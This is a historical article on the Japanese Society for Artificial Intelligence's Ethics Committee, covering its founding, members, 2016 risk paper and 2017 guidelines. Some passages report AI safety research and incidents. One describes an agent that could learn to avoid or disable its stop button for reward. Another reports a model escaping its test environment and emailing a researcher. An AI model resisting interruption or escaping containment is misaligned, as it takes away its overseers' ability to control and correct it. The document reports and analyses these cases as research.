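# The Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence: founding, members and mandate

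## Why the committee was founded in 2014, who joined and what it was asked to do

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), founded in 1986, is Japan's main academic society for research on artificial intelligence. It publishes a journal every two months and holds an annual conference. It set up its Ethics Committee in 2014, with Yutaka Matsuo, a specialist in web mining and deep learning at the University of Tokyo, as the first chair.

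The members of JSAI's ethics committee discuss what AI does to society, hold public debates and write texts. Their job is looser than that of a hospital or university ethics committee, which usually decides whether a particular study may go ahead.

### The cover of January 2014

With the first issue of 2014, the society renamed its journal from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* and redesigned the cover. For decades the cover had carried dense text and complicated diagrams. The new one showed a cleaning robot drawn as a young woman, with a broom in one hand, a book in the other and a thick cable running into her back. According to *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014), the society had hoped that the picture would appeal to more readers. Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) acknowledged in the issue's preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design*,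 that the design "might have surprised many of you."

Business Standard (2014) reported that the society had picked the design from about 100 ideas submitted to a public competition, and that the journal sold 3,000 to 3,500 copies. The cover reached far more people through the press. SIGCIS's *public controversy re cover of an AI journal*, a notice on a mailing list for historians of computing, listed the BBC, Agence France-Presse and the Asahi Shimbun among the outlets that had covered the story.

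Critics called the picture sexist. James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), the fullest outside account of the affair, quotes the scholar Jennifer Robertson's objection that the picture "equates women with housework" and implies that reading distracts working women from their tasks. Critics on social media also took the choice of picture as a sign of how few of the society's leaders were women. By 10 January JSAI had apologised, adding that the appearance of future household robots was a difficult issue that it would continue to explore.

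The journal then published a special section about the dispute over its cover in the March 2014 issue. In that section, Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014) drew on visual representation studies in *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*. Neither Shinobu Ikeda, of the Faculty of Letters at Chiba University, nor Akiko Yamasaki, of Nara Women's University, was an AI researcher. In January 2015, Osawa (2015) summarized the arguments and announced a new design in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

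### Two accounts of the origin

The Ethics Committee first met on 15 December 2014, eleven months after the apology, and again on 9 February 2015, according to the committee's own list of its meetings, JSAI's *倫理委員会の開催* (2016).

Wright calls Japan's early start in AI ethics "the direct result of a sexism debacle" and plays down the role of concern about how people were using AI or might use it. He says Arisa Ema, a researcher in science and technology studies (the study of how science and society affect each other), successfully lobbied JSAI for an ethics committee during the backlash. He cites the committee's first report on its own work, which the journal published in 2015, and a talk Ema gave at a conference in Sydney in 2018. Ema's talk is good evidence of what she did, but weaker evidence of why the society's leaders agreed.

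The members gave a different account in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), an article that all nine members of the time signed. They opened with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praising Hitler, and the media debate about lost jobs. They wrote that a discussion of AI and ethics had begun against this background in the past few years, and that JSAI had been quick to join it by setting up a committee in 2014. The main text never mentions the cover. The crash and the Tay affair were reasons to write an article in 2016, but they cannot explain the founding, because Tay dates from March 2016 and the crash became news that July, well over a year after the committee's first meeting.

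The Japanese text, *人工知能と倫理* (2016), mentions the cover at the very end, in biographical notes on the nine members. Hiromitsu Hattori, who worked on multi-agent systems at Ritsumeikan University, wrote that the public reaction to the "cover problem" prompted an interest in AI and society, which led to Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR). Hattori, Ema and others began this study group in 2014. Ema's note mentions the group and its starting year, but not why it began. Wright names Hattori and Ema as co-founders and says that AIR, too, was a response to the dispute. The group later wrote a report on AI, robotics and employment, published in 2018, for a project that supplied Japan's parliament with research.

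Matsuo's note contains only dates: editor-in-chief of the journal in fiscal 2012 and 2013, chair of the Ethics Committee from 2014.

The cover probably explains why the committee was founded in 2014, though I wouldn't treat it as the only cause. None of these accounts mentions another event that year as a trigger, and two of the people most active on AI and society in 2014 were reacting to the cover.

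When the committee reported on its first two meetings, it listed as topics the technical level of AI, the effects on jobs and on people's minds, and what organisations abroad were doing. The list did not include the drawing, which the society dealt with in the journal. Wright criticises the committee for this shift in focus, and its 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism.

### The nine members

*人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), a set of JSAI slides from June 2016, lists nine names. The table shows them alongside the people who wrote the committee's first report and those who spoke at its first open discussion, both in 2015.

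| Member | Affiliation in 2016 | Field | Author of the 2015 report | At the June 2015 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | University of Tokyo | Web mining, deep learning | Yes | Organiser |
| Toyoaki Nishida | Kyoto University | Conversational informatics | Yes | Yes |
| Koichi Hori | University of Tokyo | Systems that support creative work | Yes | Yes |
| Hideaki Takeda | National Institute of Informatics | Knowledge sharing, semantic web | Yes | Yes |
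| Satoshi Hase | Novelist | Science fiction and fantasy | Yes | Yes |
| Makoto Shiono | Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. | Business consulting | Yes | Yes |
| Hiromitsu Hattori | Ritsumeikan University | Multi-agent systems, social simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Arisa Ema | University of Tokyo | Science and technology studies | No | No |
| Katsue Nagakura | Science writer | Technology and society, medicine | No | No |

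Seven people appear on all three lists, and they very likely made up the committee in December 2014. Ema and Nagakura probably joined between the spring of 2015 and June 2016. These dates are inferred from lists of authors, so one of them may have been a member earlier without signing anything. If the dates are right, Ema pressed for the committee to be created but joined it only later.

Hori and Nishida were both former presidents of the society. Hori held the post in fiscal 2008 and 2009, and Nishida in 2010 and 2011. According to Hori's biographical note, Hori turned to ethics after years of research on AI as a tool for human creativity, having come to suspect that AI would not remain a mere tool.

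Hase wrote mostly about AI in the near future and won the Nihon SF Taisho, a Japanese science fiction prize, in 2014. That year Hase also began to think about how AI would affect even people who did not want society to change. Shiono had a law degree and advised companies and government bodies on strategy, mergers and crisis management. Matsuo listed an advisory post at Shiono's firm in *人工知能の未来* (2015), a lecture on the future of AI. Nagakura had studied veterinary medicine before reporting for the Nikkei newspaper. No committee member was a professional moral philosopher, and the committee later asked outside ethics specialists to comment on its draft code.

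Sources disagree about which novelist was on the committee. Wright names the science fiction author Taiyo Fujii as one of the nine members, but the dated lists contradict this for the committee's first years. They include Hase in 2015 and 2016, and JSAI also listed Hase among the panellists for May 2017, though with the first name Takashi. Wright's own bibliography lists Hase as a co-author of the 2015 report.

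### The mission, and the fear of hasty rules

In the 2016 slides, the committee defined its mission as clarifying, at a conceptual level, the good and bad effects of AI on society, sharing them with society and discussing them.

In its slides, under the heading "sense of crisis", the committee explained why a society of AI researchers should take this on. It argued that the ethics of AI is very hard because nobody has a clear definition of AI and forecasts of its progress differ widely. Meanwhile, Japan was in the middle of an AI boom, and somebody outside the field might at any moment issue "three laws of AI" without much thought. The phrase alludes to the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. The committee feared that such rules would become a political or marketing tool. It believed that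 researchers could prevent this only if the public heard from them, and that a code of ethics for researchers was one way to achieve that.

This was partly an attempt to claim the subject for the committee, since government bodies were also taking it up. Japan's communications ministry had begun similar discussions in 2015, and the Cabinet Office started an advisory board in May 2016. But the worry about haste was also sincere, or at least the members applied it to themselves. Matsuo and colleagues admitted that they had long wished for a simple set of three laws for AI but could not write one because there were too many questions.

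The wording of the mission changed within a year. In the 2016 version, experts were to work out the effects of AI and then share them. In a February 2017 statement, Matsuo (2017) described the task as understanding and reflecting society's various voices on AI, learning from the public "in earnest" and keeping up a dialogue with it. Matsuo still wrote in the same statement that the committee had a duty to lead the discussion in Japan because of its members' expertise.

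Wright is not persuaded by the talk of dialogue. He thinks it reflects a "deficit model", the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it and that better communication would fix this.

Neither version gave the committee power over anyone's research. Matsuo wrote in 2017 that there was "no pressing plan" for a system to check whether manuscripts or particular research projects complied with the new guidelines. He added that if most of the public and of the society's members wanted some practical procedure, the committee would revise the guidelines through further dialogue. The mission also did not cover the society's own conduct, such as how it chose its covers or its leaders, which is a notable omission given the committee's origin.

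### The first open discussion

The committee first discussed its questions before an audience on 1 June 2015, at the society's annual conference at Future University Hakodate. JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), the official account of the session, describes a full lecture hall and many questions from the floor. Two more AI researchers joined the seven members: Satoshi Kurihara, who had written the journal's preface with Matsuo, and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the internet company Dwango. The society's president, Matsubara, also took part. Matsuo had prepared three questions.

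The panel discussed whether AI would increase or reduce the number of occupations. Hattori expected mechanical work to shrink and other work to grow. Shiono said it depended on what counts as work, because jobs counted in gross domestic product would decline while vegetable gardening and volunteering would flourish. Hase was more worried about individuals, and expected income gaps among professionals to widen and careers to become harder to plan. Takeda pointed to the earlier shifts from farming to industry and then to services, and expected new occupations to follow once society had a surplus to spend. Nishida predicted that demand would fall steeply for university professors, who have to be fairly good at teaching, research and public communication, and rise for people who excel at one of them. The panel more or less agreed that occupations would not disappear altogether, but that the balance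 among them would change and people would find it harder to keep their skills current.

They disagreed on the second question, whether to regulate AI. Matsubara and Takeda thought that one should not or could not regulate it. Yamakawa accepted some limits on its use, and Hattori wanted rules where a risk was already visible. Hase could imagine restricting a risky technology until society was ready for it. Nishida wanted to reserve certain decisions for people, including the final evaluation of a person and important choices about human society. Shiono, the consultant, doubted the question itself and compared it to asking whether to regulate telephones after a crime. He argued that regulation is inseparable from the intentions and power of the regulator, who might go on using AI while denying it to everyone else.

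The last question, on the committee's own role, was what mattered most to its members for the development of AI. The wording and some of the answers presupposed that AI would be developed. Hattori wanted to talk with people in the humanities and the public, and to convey that AI was not frightening. Hase asked how to communicate with society so that it could absorb the impact more easily. Both answers fit Wright's criticism rather well. Nishida's and Shiono's answers fit it less well. Nishida wanted the society to write down the possibilities, merits and drawbacks of AI in concrete terms, and Shiono wanted attention to the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot.

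Takeda focused on the researchers, saying the committee should think hard about the ethics of designers. He said that no AI that designs itself would appear in the next 20 years or so, so every AI would have a designer. He also warned that artefacts might do harm because, unlike living things, they have not been through a process of selection.

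## What the members jointly said about AI's risks in 2016

The committee published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, in the September 2016 issue of JSAI's journal, fifteen months after the discussion in Hakodate. The nine signatories explained in a footnote that the seven-page paper grew out of the committee's discussions. They wrote that it stated opinions on which the committee had almost reached agreement, but they did not say who disagreed or about what.

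The members divided the subject into four groups of questions: the risks of AI itself, including people's fear of it; the ethics of people who use or develop AI; the effects on work and education; and the law, together with the kind of society people want. They thought harm from people misusing AI was more realistic than AI escaping human control and needed attention sooner.

### Doubts about dangerous machines

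Matsuo and colleagues attributed much of the widespread fear of AI to films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. They acknowledged that some unease was natural, because intelligence gave humans their advantage over other animals. But they noted that machines had overtaken people at arithmetic long ago, and that the internet already held more knowledge than any person.

The members wanted to answer the fear that an AI would keep rewriting itself into something better until nobody could control it. They found this fear in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in the work of Ray Kurzweil, who expected that in about 2045 technology would reach a "singularity", a point after which it advances explosively. In the committee's discussions, nearly all the experts' opinions were against the idea that AI itself posed such a risk.

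One reason was that nobody in 2016 had a workable way to build an AI that modifies itself and produces something better. The members quoted Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The other reason given was that machines would not have traits that humans owe to evolution, such as the desire to survive or the potential to dominate others. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning research, had complained at a 2015 workshop that people confuse these traits with intelligence.

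The members wrote that nobody could rule the risk out, but that experts found it hard to take seriously at the current stage. As a sign of experts' irritation, they cited a talk by Toby Walsh, a journal editor, titled *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Their loose Japanese translation of the title means roughly "the singularity will never come", which is a much bolder forecast.

### The dangers they found credible

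The members conceded that experts had misjudged technology before and that the risk therefore deserved serious thought. They thought a paper by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy on how to create a malevolent AI was somewhat sensationalist, although they explained its logic fairly: security researchers also study attacks to defend against them. They thought more highly of two technical papers from 2016.

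Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, traced accidents in machine learning to three sources: a badly specified goal, a goal impractical to check often, and poor behaviour during learning or in unfamiliar conditions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out how a system that learns from rewards can avoid learning to prevent or seek interruption by a human operator. The Japanese press had reported the second paper as Google fitting AI with an "emergency stop button". The committee's members described it more accurately as research on learning, and said that both papers convinced experts that dangerous things really could happen.

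This concession weakens the argument about evolved motives. Orseau and Armstrong imagined a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets nothing. These shutdowns roughly halve the average reward for outdoor work, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside. They warned that a robot might also learn to disable its stop button if it expects a reward from some course of action. In both cases, the reward is enough to produce the behavior, even if the robot has no wish to survive.

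In fairness to the committee, much of that paper is reassuring. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, a standard learning method called Q-learning is already safe to interrupt by their definition. They also proved that programmers can easily modify another standard method, Sarsa, to meet that definition.

Although the members criticised Bostrom, they agreed with him that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. In his best-known scenario, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible uses people as raw material. The members wrote in a footnote that this expresses the same problem as the "negative side effects" analysed by Amodei and colleagues, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is faster. The committee and Bostrom disagreed about how powerful such a machine was likely to become, which the committee could judge only from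 the state of the technology in 2016.

### How those judgments have aged

Bengio has since changed his view. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years. The committee had cited him as saying that machines lack a very similar trait. LeCun remains doubtful. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers such a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and that Dario Amodei, first author of the accidents paper and now head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent.

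More recent evidence includes a report, mentioned in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, that Anthropic's most capable model got out of its closed test environment and emailed a researcher, after which the company withheld it from the public. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), a sceptical article about AI companies' joint calls for a slowdown, blamed the hacking incident behind the alarm on a defective model whose training had failed, rather than on dangerous intelligence. Even if that is right, failed training is the kind of accident the committee found credible in 2016.

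The practical argument, that nobody has a workable approach, is also out of date. In slides for a finance ministry seminar in 2025, the AI researcher Shota Imai recalled predicting in August 2024 that AI would be able to automate most research in digital fields within five years. Six days after that prediction, The AI Scientist appeared, a system that automated most of the research process. Software that can do research can also do it on AI. However, the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Axios also cited, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

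None of the nine members is known to have retracted the 2016 passage. One of them may have misjudged the pace of progress. Imai's slides list AI researchers' failed forecasts, including one by a teacher, "Professor M", described as Japan's foremost AI expert, who had expected AI to understand language by about 2025. Imai thought ChatGPT had nearly managed this in 2022. The description fits Matsuo, though Imai gave no name, and an error about when AI would understand language would not show a change of mind about its risks.

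Matsuo has remained involved in the subject. The biography in Matsuo's presentation *生成AI時代の人材育成*, on training people for the age of generative AI, lists Matsuo as chair of the government's AI Strategy Council from 2023. In April 2024 Matsuo joined the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute for *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？*, a Japan Spotlight round table on whether AI is humanity's enemy or ally.

### Chatbots and attachment

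On the human side, the members first discussed an extreme case from July 2016, in which Dallas police killed a gunman by sending in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives. A person steered the robot by remote control, so the members doubted that it counted as AI, but they thought that other countries needed to discuss military uses early. They considered such uses unthinkable in Japan and suggested that the country might become known for peaceful AI.

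The members gave more thought to a danger that they said few people had noticed, which is that people tend to become too attached to anything that can talk or communicate with them. They pointed to ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s that absorbed its users, and to the funerals people had held for their Sony AIBO robot dogs. If people respond this way to crude machines, then whoever controls a much better one can manipulate a person into buying something, committing a crime or falling in love. A documentary by the broadcaster NHK in May 2016 had already shown a man who was in love with the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it.

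Matsuo and colleagues then asked whether a company may present a product in a particular way if it has studied the customer so thoroughly that it knows this is certain to produce a sale. They treated this as a question about self-determination, about how far to respect a person's will once technology can control it, and did not answer it.

The argument about chatbots is stronger than the passage on the singularity because it does not depend on a forecast about superhuman machines. It requires only that a chatbot be good company and that somebody profit from that. The members concluded that people who use or develop AI need a proper sense of ethics, and presented their draft code of June 2016 as a first step. This remedy is less convincing, because a code for AI researchers does little to restrain a company that earns money from people's attachment to its chatbot.

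### Work, law and the "artificial person"

The members were wary of well-known forecasts that about half of all occupations were at risk. They preferred an analysis of 800 occupations and more than 2,000 tasks by the consultancy McKinsey, which concluded that tasks disappear rather than whole jobs. Japanese railway staff who used to punch tickets, for example, kept their jobs after automatic gates arrived but did different work. The members admitted that some people would be unable to adapt and would need retraining and a new safety net. They also thought economic growth mattered, since a growing economy has more to redistribute.

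The members expected people to keep learning throughout their lives, because knowledge would go out of date faster. They thought the abilities to spot problems and to communicate would stay valuable whatever AI could do.

When a self-driving car crashed in 2016, the driver was responsible. Matsuo and colleagues reasoned that once cars make decisions themselves, responsibility may pass to the manufacturer, and insurance will have to change as well. The law already treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The committee suggested that it might one day also recognise an "artificial person", alongside natural persons and companies. Artificial persons might compete on safety, as companies compete for profit.

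The comparison is ingenious, but a company's legal status is useful because the company has money to pay damages, and owners and directors who want it to do well. The members did not say what an artificial person would own, who would answer for it or who would gain from its good safety record. Without those answers, the new status could let manufacturers avoid paying damages. The idea that AI might have its own place in society reappeared the following year in Article 9 of the society's guidelines.

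The members also raised more immediate legal questions, such as who owns a model trained on other people's data. They pointed out that a human inventor cannot trace where an idea came from, whereas the data behind a machine-learning model may be traceable. They wondered, too, whether people have a right to have small offences overlooked once cameras can detect every traffic violation.

Later in the article they imagined a society in which AI measures each worker's effort and distributes wealth accordingly, so that nobody can live off the work of others. They suggested that this might finally make an ideal socialist state possible, but asked whether the story was too optimistic. The scenario also fits poorly with the right to be overlooked, since measuring everyone's effort means watching everyone at work.

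### From the journal to the government

The article reached the government within days. The Cabinet Office's advisory board on AI and human society held its fourth meeting on 6 September 2016, and the minutes list *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* as the second reference paper, submitted by Matsuo. Matsuo and Ema were both board members and attended.

Much of that meeting dealt with the same issues. The board's secretariat raised the worry that AI might manipulate people's feelings and behaviour without their knowledge. A secretariat member said that banning AI from acting on people's emotions altogether would make it impossible to develop conversational AI, so the board had to consider how much to allow. Another speaker argued that ethical views would inevitably change along with the technology. Ema replied that this was why ethics also had to identify what needed protecting, including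 the choice to deal with a human being.

Izumi Hayashi, a board member and self-described outsider to the field, still took the possibility of the singularity seriously, and pointed to a survey response from someone who had never heard a reasonable explanation of why it would not happen. Hayashi also worried that other countries might develop AI for uses that Japan would not choose, and drew a comparison with nuclear weapons.

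The overlap does not prove that the article shaped the board's thinking. The secretariat had prepared its list of issues for the same meeting at which Matsuo submitted the article, so the overlap more likely came from Matsuo's and Ema's own contributions. The headings of the board's final report of March 2017 again include hidden manipulation of feelings, as well as dependence on AI, and a note cites the committee's 2015 report. In an English table of the board's questions, Japan's Cabinet Office asked whether an AI agent that passes for a human violates human dignity, and whether such agents must always identify themselves.

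The evidence of influence is more direct at the communications ministry. Wright reports in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that the ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, which first met in October 2016, drew on the JSAI committee to help set its agenda and included several of the same experts. Wright suggests that such overlaps reflect how few people in Japan worked on these questions. The overlap continued in a Cabinet Office council on social principles for AI, whose minutes list Matsuo, Hori and Ema as members in July 2018.

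The committee's members were close to agreement about control, but the experts at the ministry's conference were divided. One of Wright's interviewees, who helped draft the conference's principles, recalled that the computer scientists expected future AI to be beyond human control, while the lawyers insisted that people had to stay in charge of it. The drafters kept the principles abstract and non-binding so that both groups could accept them.

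## How the committee wrote the society's ethical guidelines, 2016-2017

The committee presented its draft code on 6 June 2016, in an open discussion at the society's annual conference. According to a note at the top, the draft was for gathering opinions and did not express the society's official view. In September, the members described it as a first step.

Matsuo later told an audience that the committee turned to a code because its discussions of AI ethics had produced no common conclusion (JSAI, 2017). A code for researchers gave people something concrete to argue about. In the slides for the June discussion, JSAI called the code one possible form and invited the audience to debate whether it was a good idea.

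The society posted the draft online on 7 June 2016 and published answers to the audience's comments on 30 June (JSAI, 2017). The committee also took comments over the internet and agreed on a revised version in December. The society's board approved the final text in 2017, and the committee announced it on 28 February.

Ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee also gave advice, but it is unclear when. In the English version of the February statement, Matsuo placed their advice before the December revision and treated the December text as final. In a Korean translation of the statement, JSAI placed the advice after December and mentioned further corrections. The Korean order looks more likely, because Matsuo later recalled that the board of directors had also commented, presumably shortly before approving the text. Either way, readers cannot tell from the June and February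 texts alone who prompted a given change.

### The ten points of June 2016

In the draft's preamble, JSAI warned that AI might affect people in areas its developers could not foresee, and that research might harm society whether or not anyone intended it. The committee wanted the code to apply to everyone who researches or develops AI, and wanted them to swear to obey it. Under its ten points, they would:

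1. contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, and remove threats to human safety;
2. behave honestly, make no false or unclear claims, and explain the limits and problems of their systems;
3. be fair, and not discriminate by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation, disability or the like;
4. keep improving their own abilities;
5. check what their AI leads to and warn society of potential dangers;
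6. "enlighten" society about what AI can and cannot do, and speak up when society has the wrong idea;
7. obey the law, and respect intellectual property and agreements;
8. do no harm to others, keep out of other people's systems and data without permission, and repair any harm they cause by accident;
9. respect privacy, and not reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent;
10. demand an explanation from anyone they find misusing AI, prevent the misuse if the explanation is inadequate, and make sure that nobody suffers for reporting it.

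Point 10 was demanding, as it would have required individual researchers to confront people who misused AI, with no guidance on how to stop them. But Point 7 had a surprisingly permissive clause. A researcher who judged that the law did not fit the technology had to take responsibility for the consequences, which reads almost like permission to break the law at one's own risk.

### Tutiya's case for a code

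Shun Tutiya, a professor at Japan's National Institution for Academic Degrees and Quality Enhancement of Higher Education, was one of the speakers on 6 June. In slides that JSAI published, he argued that AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI because they had not decided what responsibility they had to society for the results of their own research. He added that they were only one part of a society that contains AI, so they had no special authority over what that society should look like. They could, however, show that they understood the ethics of ordinary citizens and were willing to explain their expertise in terms others could follow.

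Tutiya thought both problems made a code indispensable. In his view, AI researchers needed to declare that they were not a cult, and he compared such a declaration to doctors' Hippocratic oath.

Wright mistakenly describes Tutiya as a committee member. The committee's June 2016 list does not include him, and Matsuo called him "one of the panelists". The committee was therefore quoting an outsider when it repeated his praise for its work, though Matsuo added that Tutiya had described its intentions accurately.

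Tutiya also proposed sorting the draft's points into two groups. The first, points 8, 7, 9 and 3 on harm, law, privacy and fairness, would show that researchers followed the same ethics as other citizens. The second, points 2, 5, 6, 10 and 4 on honesty, warnings, public understanding, accountability and self-improvement, would show that they also had professional ethics. He left out point 1, the general promise to humanity, and thought the second group contained overlaps and confusion.

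He made three further suggestions. The code needed a "meta-clause" requiring researchers to follow the code and get others to follow it. The committee might reorganise the text to reflect what is special about AI as a product, a subject he called "the machine question". The committee should also avoid promising what researchers could not do, and leave the details to separate guidelines for action.

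### From ten points to nine articles

The table sets the final articles beside the draft points they came from. It follows the Japanese text published by JSAI, which differs in places from the official English version.

| Article in 2017 | Draft points | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | 1 | Adds human dignity; members only have to try to remove threats to safety |
| 2. Laws and regulations | 7 and 8 | Drops the clause on ill-fitting laws, the ban on unauthorised access and the duty to repair accidental harm |
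| 3. Privacy | 9 | Replaces the limits on reusing data with a duty to follow the relevant law |
| 4. Fairness | 3 | Drops the list of grounds for discrimination |
| 5. Safety | None | New: attention to safety, control and confidentiality, and information for users |
| 6. Integrity | 2 | Little change |
| 7. Responsibility to society | 5 and 10 | Drops the duty to demand an explanation; members try to prevent misuse |
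| 8. Dialogue with society and self-improvement | 6 and 4 | Replaces "enlightening" society with learning from it |
| 9. Compliance by AI | None | New |

The new order follows Tutiya's grouping closely. The draft had mixed civic and professional duties, but in the final text, Articles 2 to 4 contain exactly the points he had assigned to citizens, and Articles 6 to 8 contain exactly those he had assigned to professionals. Matsuo never credited Tutiya with the new order, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

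The origin of Article 5, which asks members to recognise their responsibility for controlling AI, is harder to trace, because the committee doubted in 2016 that AI would escape human control. However, the committee also considered accidents plausible, and even a system that is not superhuman can be hard to control.

The committee also loosened the text's requirements and narrowed its audience. It now called the text "guidelines" instead of a "code", addressed it to the society's own members instead of everyone who works on AI, and required no oath. In the Japanese version, members only "try" to act in accordance with the guidelines. In the English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, they "shall undertake and comply with" them, so a foreign reader could easily think that the society had bound its members more firmly than it had. The two versions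 also differ on who approves changes, which is the board in Japanese and the committee in English.

### Article 9

Under Article 9, an AI must follow the guidelines as JSAI members do if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society," meaning human society. The Japanese text differs slightly in requiring that the AI be *able* to follow them as members do.

The article sets a condition for future AI. It does not make any AI a member of anything or oblige researchers to build one that could qualify. Matsuo acknowledged in May 2017 that the necessary technology did not exist yet, and said high-level AI should follow the guidelines once somebody had created it.

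The draft already contained a hint of this idea in point 9, which required both researchers and "systems containing AI" to respect privacy. The committee removed the reference to systems from the privacy article and wrote a new article that applied all the duties to AI. Tutiya's meta-clause and his remark about the machine question may also have influenced this change, although he had proposed only that researchers should get others to obey the code.

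Matsuo gave two reasons for including the article. First, he called the guidelines "reflexive", meaning that they also apply to the things people make by following them, and compared this to Asimov's laws for robots. Second, he thought many Japanese people could easily picture AI as a member of society because they had grown up with Astro Boy, a robot boy, and Doraemon, a robot cat. He also noted that the European Union was discussing whether to give robots legal personhood, an idea close to the "artificial person" of the 2016 article.

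Article 9 is hard to use as a rule. The committee wrote the other eight articles for human professionals, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to learn earnestly from society or to support others in improving themselves. Article 5 is especially difficult, because an AI that followed it as members do would share responsibility for keeping AI, presumably including itself, under control. The committee also did not say who would decide whether an AI had met Article 9's condition.

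Matsuo, however, meant the article to start an argument about what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. It was fairly successful. At the open discussion of May 2017, which a shorter report by JSAI (2017) summarises, the guest speaker Danit Gal pressed the committee on these questions. Gal worked on ethics for the IEEE, the international engineers' association. She pointed out that people do not yet fully understand human intelligence, but are building AI in their own image and expecting it to be as accountable as a human. If the Japanese saw AI as a future partner, she asked, should the guidelines not also consider its rights and obligations?

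Matsuo replied that Japanese culture tends to treat AI as a partner, and mentioned Astro Boy and the myriad gods of Japanese tradition. Another panelist thought that AI would need to be recognized as a legal person. Gal then asked whether an AI partner would get basic rights such as freedom of expression and autonomy without supervision. The panelists thought it would deserve freedom of expression, and added that it would have to communicate with people to fulfil its responsibilities. The summary includes no answer about supervision, which was the harder part of the question because members had just made promises about control.

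In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright connects Article 9 with "technoanimism", the idea that Japanese people draw a less rigid line between humans and machines than people in the West. AI researchers often present this as a major cultural difference, but Wright cites scholars who dispute it. Japan's communications ministry shared the society's concern for privacy, fairness and accountability in its AI principles of 2017 and 2018, but it did not adopt the idea or ask AI itself to follow the principles.

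### A text without a checking system

The guidelines included no system for checking papers or research projects, because the committee first wanted the public and the society's members to discuss the guidelines and reach a consensus. When a member of the public asked in May 2017 about restrictions on research, the panelists said there would be none. They hoped that researchers would use the text to reflect on their own work.

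There were also practical obstacles. In April and May 2017, Ema and the science writer Nagakura, both committee members, organised workshops on a similar document by the IEEE. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) lists the participants' comments without names. One academic in information science said that publishing guidelines had given JSAI more responsibility, but that it would be hard to create a system, run by its editorial committee for instance, to guarantee that people followed them. In another comment, someone from the same field asked who would detect an ethical problem and which organisation would have the power to investigate it.

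These difficulties apply less to the journal than to research in general. Editors already read every manuscript and could have asked authors for a short statement on possible misuse without investigating anyone.

### Wright's criticism

Wright complains that the guidelines do not mention sexism or gender discrimination, despite the dispute over the cover, and that they treat public concern as a problem of communication.

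He is right about the missing words, and the omission looks worse when compared with the draft. In June 2016 the committee listed sex among the grounds on which researchers must not discriminate, but by February 2017 it had removed the list. The decision may not have been about gender, because the list also included race, religion and disability, and the committee shortened most of the other points too. But the change also narrowed the duty, from researchers not discriminating at all to members taking care not to discriminate when they develop AI (Article 4). Choosing a picture for a journal is not AI development, so the final article would not clearly cover the incident that led to the committee's founding.

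The subject came up again at the workshops, where one participant wanted a rule against building AI on data that reflected contempt for women, or at least a way to check continually for such bias. An academic in information science replied that this was a problem of politics, not technology. The academic may have had no connection with the committee, but the exchange gives some support to Wright's view of the field.

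The complaint about communication is only partly fair. Wright relies on Matsuo's statement, which is strong evidence for it. Matsuo wrote that the guidelines expressed "what is obvious", that the JSAI does research for the benefit of society, and he quoted Tutiya on the need to show that researchers "are not mad scientists." A dialogue that opens with this message starts from the assumption that the public is worried for no good reason.

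The guidelines moved away from what Wright calls the deficit model. Point 6 of the draft was a clear example of that model, since it told researchers to enlighten the public and correct its errors. In Article 8, the committee replaced this with a duty to recognise that society has many views of AI and to learn from them. In May 2017, Gal said that this feature made the guidelines unique. Wright misses the change because he does not discuss the draft.

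The committee also did some of what it promised. It collected comments, published answers and discussed the text in public twice. But the public had no part in the decision, which remained with the board, so "consultation" would be a more accurate word for the process than "dialogue".

Wright also argues that a focus on science fiction lets researchers carry on as before, because the ethical rules will matter only for future advanced AI. Article 9 does matter only for such AI, but the other eight articles apply to researchers now. They have little effect on current research because nobody enforces them.

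### The comparison of May 2017

The committee discussed the finished guidelines in public in Nagoya on 24 May 2017. About half the audience came from outside the society. Several other organisations had published texts on AI and ethics in the previous six months. Ema opened the session by dividing the subject into three parts.

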